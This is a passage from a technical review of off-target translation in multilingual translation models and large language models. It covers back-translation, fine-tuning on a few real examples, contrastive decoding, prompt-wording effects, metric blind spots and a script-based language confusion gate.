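Separate vocabularies and back-translation differ by four percentage points in off-target rate, which would account for about half a BLEU point, but their BLEU scores differ by four points. The synthetic pairs produced by back-translation must therefore have improved translation itself.

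*Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces* reaches a similar result with a newer method, which inserts one copy of the target-language tag for each source piece and lets the decoder read only those copies, not the source. In a 24-layer model, this cut the off-target rate from 19% to under 4%, but zero-shot translation still averaged 12.3 spBLEU, against 29.9 in the supervised directions. Off-target output is therefore a real cause of low scores where it is common, as in the base OPUS-100 model, but a minor one in models that mostly produce the right language.

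### Synthetic pairs or a little real data

This also helps explain why back-translation produced large gains for Zhang and colleagues but small ones for Rios and colleagues. Rios and colleagues made 250,000 synthetic pairs for each zero-shot direction, but BLEU rose by only 0.7 in the model trained on English-centric data and by 1.2 in the one with extra French–Finnish and Czech–German pairs. Both models already produced output in the right language more than 93% of the time, so there was little off-target output to correct. The supervised directions lost 0.7 to 0.9 points.

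Chen and colleagues gained 6.2 points by having the model translate 100,000 English sentences into all ten other languages and pairing the translations with one another. This differs from usual back-translation. Both sides of each pair are synthetic, but they come from supervised directions, so the data does not depend on the model's weak zero-shot translation. The procedure took 24 GPU-days and nearly doubled the training time. Translation from English fell from 24.8 to 23.4 BLEU.

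Real data helped more than back-translation in Rios and colleagues' experiments. Their two extra language pairs added 3.1 points on directions that still had no data, over four times what back-translation added to the English-centric model. Using both gave the best score, 25.2.

Later work needed far less real data. In *How Far can 100 Samples Go?*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an English-centric model of eight European languages on a single sentence in all eight, which gives one example for each of the 56 directions. The off-target rate fell from 51.8% to 1.9%. The zero-shot chrF score rose from 25.7 to 36.2, and a hundred sentences brought it to 39.3 (chrF runs from 0 to 100 and is based mainly on overlapping characters). One sentence cannot teach a model to translate from Finnish to Italian, so the model must have had most of that ability already. Translations that were already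 in the right language also improved, so the fine-tuning did more than correct the language.

When Wu and colleagues used examples made of number strings, which look the same in every language, the off-target rate fell only to 46.1%, whereas pairs of single words from bilingual dictionaries reduced it to 3.6%. Training on new combinations of source and tag is evidently not enough if nothing in the target shows which language the tag stands for.

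Wu and colleagues also tested a model with English and 30 other languages. Fine-tuning on a hundred sentences added 8.1 chrF points with the tag on the source side, as in the 2020 paper, and supervised scores barely changed. Yang and colleagues had lost about five BLEU points on supervised directions when they fine-tuned on real non-English pairs. Wu and colleagues probably avoided this loss by including the English directions in their fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on a random tenth of the directions worked about as well as using all of them, so the amount of real data need not grow with the square of the number of languages.

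These results support Zhang and colleagues' view that missing non-English pairs matter, but they suggest that ROBT's millions of synthetic pairs are unnecessary for getting the language right, at least where a few professional translations exist. Translating well in every direction is harder than producing the right language. *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (2020) introduced M2M-100, a 100-language model that Facebook AI trained on mined translations for thousands of directions, and reports gains of more than 10 BLEU between non-English languages. When Tan and Monz tested the 1.2-billion-parameter version of M2M-100, directions with training data averaged 18.9 BLEU and those without averaged 9.9.

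Developers still use synthetic data, but it no longer has to come from the model being trained. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes using up to 10,000 synthetic examples per language pair to train Google's translation models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger general-purpose model, generated 128 candidate translations of each selected sentence, and the one with the best automatic quality score was kept. This is the reverse of back-translation, because the source is real text and the target is synthetic. Unlike back-translation, it doesn't depend on the trained model's own zero-shot quality, which Rios and colleagues saw as a weakness, but it requires a stronger translator.

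## From translation models to large language models: correcting the language at output

Random online back-translation needs up to 100,000 further training steps, so it doesn't help someone who wants to use a downloaded model as it is. In *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) change only the method for selecting the model's output.

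### Subtracting the wrong language

Language-contrastive decoding runs the same model on the same sentence under several target-language tags. If the user wants German from French, the model computes the probability of each possible next word piece under the German tag, and again under the tags for English and French, the two languages it is most likely to slip into. A piece that is also very probable under the English tag is suspect. The score of a translation Y of the source X is

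s(Y) = Σ −log( p(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎, X, l) − λ Σ p(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎, X, l′) ),

where yᵢ is the i-th piece, y₍<ᵢ₎ the pieces before it, l the requested language, and l′ runs over the unwanted ones. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the best translation is the one with the lowest score.

Suppose the model is choosing its first word. The numbers here are invented, with λ = 0.1.

| Candidate | German tag | English tag | French tag | After subtraction |
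|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.380 |
| "Der" | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 − 0.002 − 0.005 = 0.393 |

Ordinary decoding favors "The", but the contrast changes the choice to "Der". At this weight, which the paper uses, the two penalties together can remove at most 0.2, so the method rarely changes the choice unless the scores are close. If "The" had started at 0.80 and "Der" at 0.10, "The" would still have scored much higher. The first word probably matters most, since later words tend to follow its language.

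Unlike vocabulary masking, this doesn't require a list of the pieces each language uses, but it takes more computation because the model has to run once for every tag.

### A separate contrast for hallucination

The same paper also addresses hallucination, which is output detached from the content of the source, such as a fluent sentence about something else or a repeated phrase. Off-target translation is a different failure, because output in the wrong language can still convey everything in the source.

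Source-contrastive decoding therefore changes the source sentence and keeps the language tag. The model computes each piece's probability twice, once given the real source and once given a random other sentence from the same document, then subtracts 0.7 times the second probability from the first. A hallucinated piece is about as likely with either source. To use invented numbers again, a hallucinated piece with a probability of 0.6 under both sources scores 0.18, while a faithful piece with 0.5 under the real source and 0.01 under the random one scores 0.493.

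This does not suppress a good translation into English, because such a translation depends on the source as much as a German one would. It could even promote the English translation if the model's top-ranked output was a hallucination in the requested language and the English version ranked next.

### Results on 57 directions

Sennrich and colleagues tested both contrasts on the 418-million-parameter version of M2M-100 and on SMaLL-100, a small model that learned from the largest M2M-100. Most of the 57 translation directions involve languages with little data, such as Zulu, Pashto and Asturian. The following results are for M2M-100 over 57,684 outputs, using the chrF2 version of chrF.

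| Decoding | Outputs in English | Outputs in source language | chrF2 below 10 | Repetition loops | Average chrF2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 260 | 55 | 7.3% | 9.3% | 39.0 |
| Source contrast | 375 | 47 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 40.3 |
| Both contrasts | 88 | 28 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 40.7 |

The source contrast increased English output, and the language contrast more than reversed the increase. In translation from Asturian to Zulu, the share of English outputs rose from 5.5% to 9.9% and then fell to 2.7%.

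Outputs with chrF2 below 10 include both hallucinations and text in the wrong language, but the other columns help to separate the two. Ordinary decoding produced about 4,200 such outputs and only 315 in English or the source language, so the great majority must have failed in some other way. Adding the language contrast reduced the number of outputs below 10 by roughly 700 and the number in English or the source language by only 306, so it evidently suppresses some hallucinations too. Repetition loops also became rarer, perhaps because a loop, once started, is about equally likely under any language tag.

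Croatian to Serbian improved by 2.3 points when the researchers added the language contrast, but part of that gain was accidental. Serbian has two alphabets, and the reference translations use Cyrillic. Penalizing Croatian, which uses the Latin alphabet, pushed the model towards Cyrillic and so towards the references.

The two contrasts lowered average chrF2 from 61.3 to 60.7 for translation between English and German or French, where ordinary decoding produced no very poor outputs. The researchers used the same weights everywhere and suggested that later work could adjust them or switch the contrasts off for some directions.

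M2M-100 was trained on thousands of translation directions, and only about 0.5% of its outputs are wrongly in English or the source language. The experiment is therefore a weak test against off-target translation, though a good one against hallucination. We can't infer from it what a weight of 0.1 would do for the base OPUS-100 model of 2020, which produced off-target translations far more often.

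### Asking in words instead of with a tag

A large language model learns from general text to predict the next piece of text, and users ask it for translations in ordinary words. Sennrich and colleagues tested their method on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 model. When they asked for German translations of English sentences, the output was very often in English, even with an example translation in the prompt. Because there was no language tag to swap, they used a second prompt that asked for English instead of German and subtracted its probabilities from those of the first.

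The off-target rate generally fell as the weight rose. Average chrF2 into German rose from 52.3 to 52.9 at a weight of 0.5, then dropped to 51.5 at 0.9. The gain is small for a fault they call very common. Still, the trial shows that the idea works without a special token, as long as one can state the wrong request as well as the right one.

With large language models, the wording of the prompt can also cause errors. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, added spelling mistakes, clumsy phrases and random typos to the prompts of six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Heavy errors lowered the share of outputs in the requested language for every model and every language pair. The researchers never altered the language names, so even a prompt that began "Tranzlate dhiss from" stated the source and target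 correctly, but the models still sometimes failed to produce the requested language. When they did translate, the quality usually held up.

A tagged translation model has no equivalent of this, because its tag is always the same token. It also doesn't produce chatty answers, which complicate the measurements. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, compared a bare prompt, containing only the two language names and the source text, with one that asked the model to output only the translation. They tested 22 directions with 3,000 sentences each. The table shows results for some of their models.

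| Model | Wrong language, bare prompt | Added explanations, bare prompt | Wrong language, "only output" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, chat mode | 11.65% | 59.17% | 0.37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.82% | 97.32% | 0.46% |
| Tower-Plus 72B | 2.05% | 3.34% | 0.58% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 1.18% | 2.95% | 0.68% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.67% | 29.47% | 4.03% |
| T5Gemma XL | 25.41% | 33.88% | 14.23% |

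Most of Gemma's 32% is not off-target translation in the sense of the 2020 paper. In one example, Gemma translated a sentence about oil prices into Czech and then explained its word choices at length in English. A detector run on the whole output can easily label it English. The last column is a fairer measure. There, the better models are below 1%, low enough that detector errors could account for much of it. T5Gemma, a 4-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model, still produced the wrong language one time in seven.

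Extra reasoning before the answer had no consistent effect. DeepSeek's rate rose to 1.90% in reasoning mode, while the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B, at 0.52%, did slightly better than the ordinary version.

In this test too, a model could write in the right language and still translate badly. Tower-Plus scored 0.50 BLEU from English to Tamil, while Gemma scored 9.71. Tower-Plus's wrong-language rate over the whole test was 0.58%, or about 380 outputs. Even if all of them were among the 3,000 Tamil sentences, the detector would have accepted at least 87% of its Tamil output as Tamil.

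### Which languages the model has seen

Some models translate into the wrong language far more often for some languages than for others, which prompts alone cannot explain. Stap and Monz (2025), in *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation*, studied TowerBase, a version of Llama 2 with further training on ten languages. They tested all 132 directions among twelve languages, six of them from that further training. Between those six, the model kept to the requested language. The share of off-target outputs was 44% when only one of the two languages was among the six, and 65% when neither was.

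The translated text in TowerBase's training was English-centric, according to Stap (2025), *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, which matters for the 2020 diagnosis. Stap classes directions such as Dutch to Korean as supervised because the model trained on both languages. It had probably trained on few or no Dutch–Korean pairs, yet its output was still in Korean. The 2020 model had also trained on plenty of French and German, but it usually failed to translate from one to the other. For a large language model, then, missing pairs seem to matter less than the amount of training text in the languages concerned. Llama 2's original training text was about 90% English.

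The remedy for off-target translation applies to large language models better than the diagnosis does. Stap and Monz fine-tuned TowerBase on 1,997 sentences that professionals had translated into all the languages. Training on the 30 directions among the six familiar languages cut the off-target rates from 44% to 13% and from 65% to 31%, although none of the affected directions were in the data. Training on all 132 directions cut both rates to zero, but then no direction was zero-shot. These results fit what Wu and colleagues found in an encoder-decoder model, where a few real examples in varied directions produced most of the improvement.

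Fine-tuning only on pairs with English can make off-target translation worse. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version of TowerBase on ten English-centric directions raised its off-target rate between unfamiliar languages from 39% to 80%. Stap suspects that the larger model overfitted to the narrow data. This is the closest match in a large language model to the old problem of translation models trained only on pairs with English.

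The benefit of adding translation directions eventually levels off. Increasing them from 132 to 272 raised quality between the unfamiliar languages by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered quality between the familiar ones by 0.003.

### When the metric misses the error

Those quality scores come from COMET, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. COMET has largely replaced BLEU in research on large language models, but Schmidtová and colleagues warn that it doesn't penalize output in the wrong language. They say it may give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian, though they did not measure how often this happens.

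BLEU errs in the opposite direction. Stap and Monz set the score of every off-target output to zero, so that failures COMET can miss lower the result, though the result then depends on the language detector.

Qian and Scherrer used ordinary COMET, and their results show that it can diverge widely from BLEU. From English to Polish, Qwen2.5 32B and the much smaller Qwen3 4B Instruct had almost the same COMET scores, 0.810 and 0.814, but their BLEU scores were 2.37 and 12.84. The most likely cause is extra text, since Qwen2.5 added explanations to 7% of its outputs across the test. It also used the wrong language in 4%, and neither problem is apparent from the COMET scores alone.

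### One wrong word at a time

Large language models can also switch to the wrong language for only a word or two, for instance by putting a Chinese character in a Hebrew sentence. Researchers call this language confusion, a term that also covers entire answers in an unwanted language. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the brief switches in *Language Confusion Gate*. (The first author is Collin Zhang of Cornell and Alibaba's Qwen team, not the Biao Zhang of the 2020 paper.) They chose English sentences whose reference translations contain no Latin letters, had models translate them into languages with non-Latin scripts, and counted every output with even one character from an unwanted script.

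GPT-5-Chat put Chinese or Japanese characters into 0.57% of its outputs and Latin letters into 0.67%. The figures were 0.00% and 0.35% for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.04% and 0.50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2.27% and 5.07% for the largest Qwen3 model. These 2025 models have since been superseded. The figures also aren't off-target rates, because an output with one stray letter may be an excellent translation, and counting scripts would miss a Spanish answer to a request for Portuguese.

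The team examined the points in Qwen3 8B's output where a token from another language was among the candidates. The wrong-language token ranked first 57% of the time, so always taking the top candidate lowered the rate of Chinese and Japanese intrusions only from 4.5% to 4.2%. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.3% of the time. This suggests, as Wang and colleagues' masking experiment had for encoder-decoder models, that the model often has a usable continuation in the right language but ranks it too low.

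Part of the reason lies in how the model scores its vocabulary. Each piece has a vector e, and its raw score is the product of that vector with the model's current state h:

score = ‖h‖ · ‖e‖ · cos(h, e).

The cosine measures how well the piece fits the context, but a longer vector also raises the score when the cosine is positive. With invented numbers, a Chinese piece with cosine 0.30 and length 1.2 scores 0.36, while a Hebrew piece with cosine 0.33 and length 1.0 scores only 0.33, even though it fits better. In Qwen3 8B, 10.7% of the Chinese and Japanese pieces are among the longest 5% of all vectors, compared with 0.14% of the pieces in the group that includes Hebrew, Arabic and Thai. Vector length can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, since both have many long vectors.

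As a remedy, the team added a small network, called the gate, that uses the model's state to predict which groups of scripts may come next. They trained it on the model's own top candidates after dividing out the length of the vectors. The gate blocks a token only when it is in a forbidden script and could otherwise be sampled. In Qwen3 8B, it cut Chinese and Japanese intrusions from 4.5% to 0.1% and Latin ones from 12.1% to 2.0%, while BLEU stayed at 12.1.

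Training the model itself to prefer answers in a single language matched the gate on Llama 3.1 8B but did much worse on Qwen3 8B. It also lowered Qwen's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test from 61.4% to 57.3%, while the gate left accuracy almost unchanged.

The gate also blocks some intentional language mixing. A Korean sentence about programming, for example, may need the word "Python". On sentences whose references contain Latin letters, the gate reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's outputs with such letters from 46% to 26%, below the 38% in the human translations. When annotators had judged the English in an output to be natural, the gate let it through 87% of the time.

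The gate also works only between languages with different scripts. French, German and English all use the Latin alphabet, so it could not have corrected either of the French-to-German failures that Biao Zhang and colleagues gave as examples in 2020. Language-contrastive decoding can at least address that case, because it compares requests for different languages and doesn't rely on letters to identify a piece's language.
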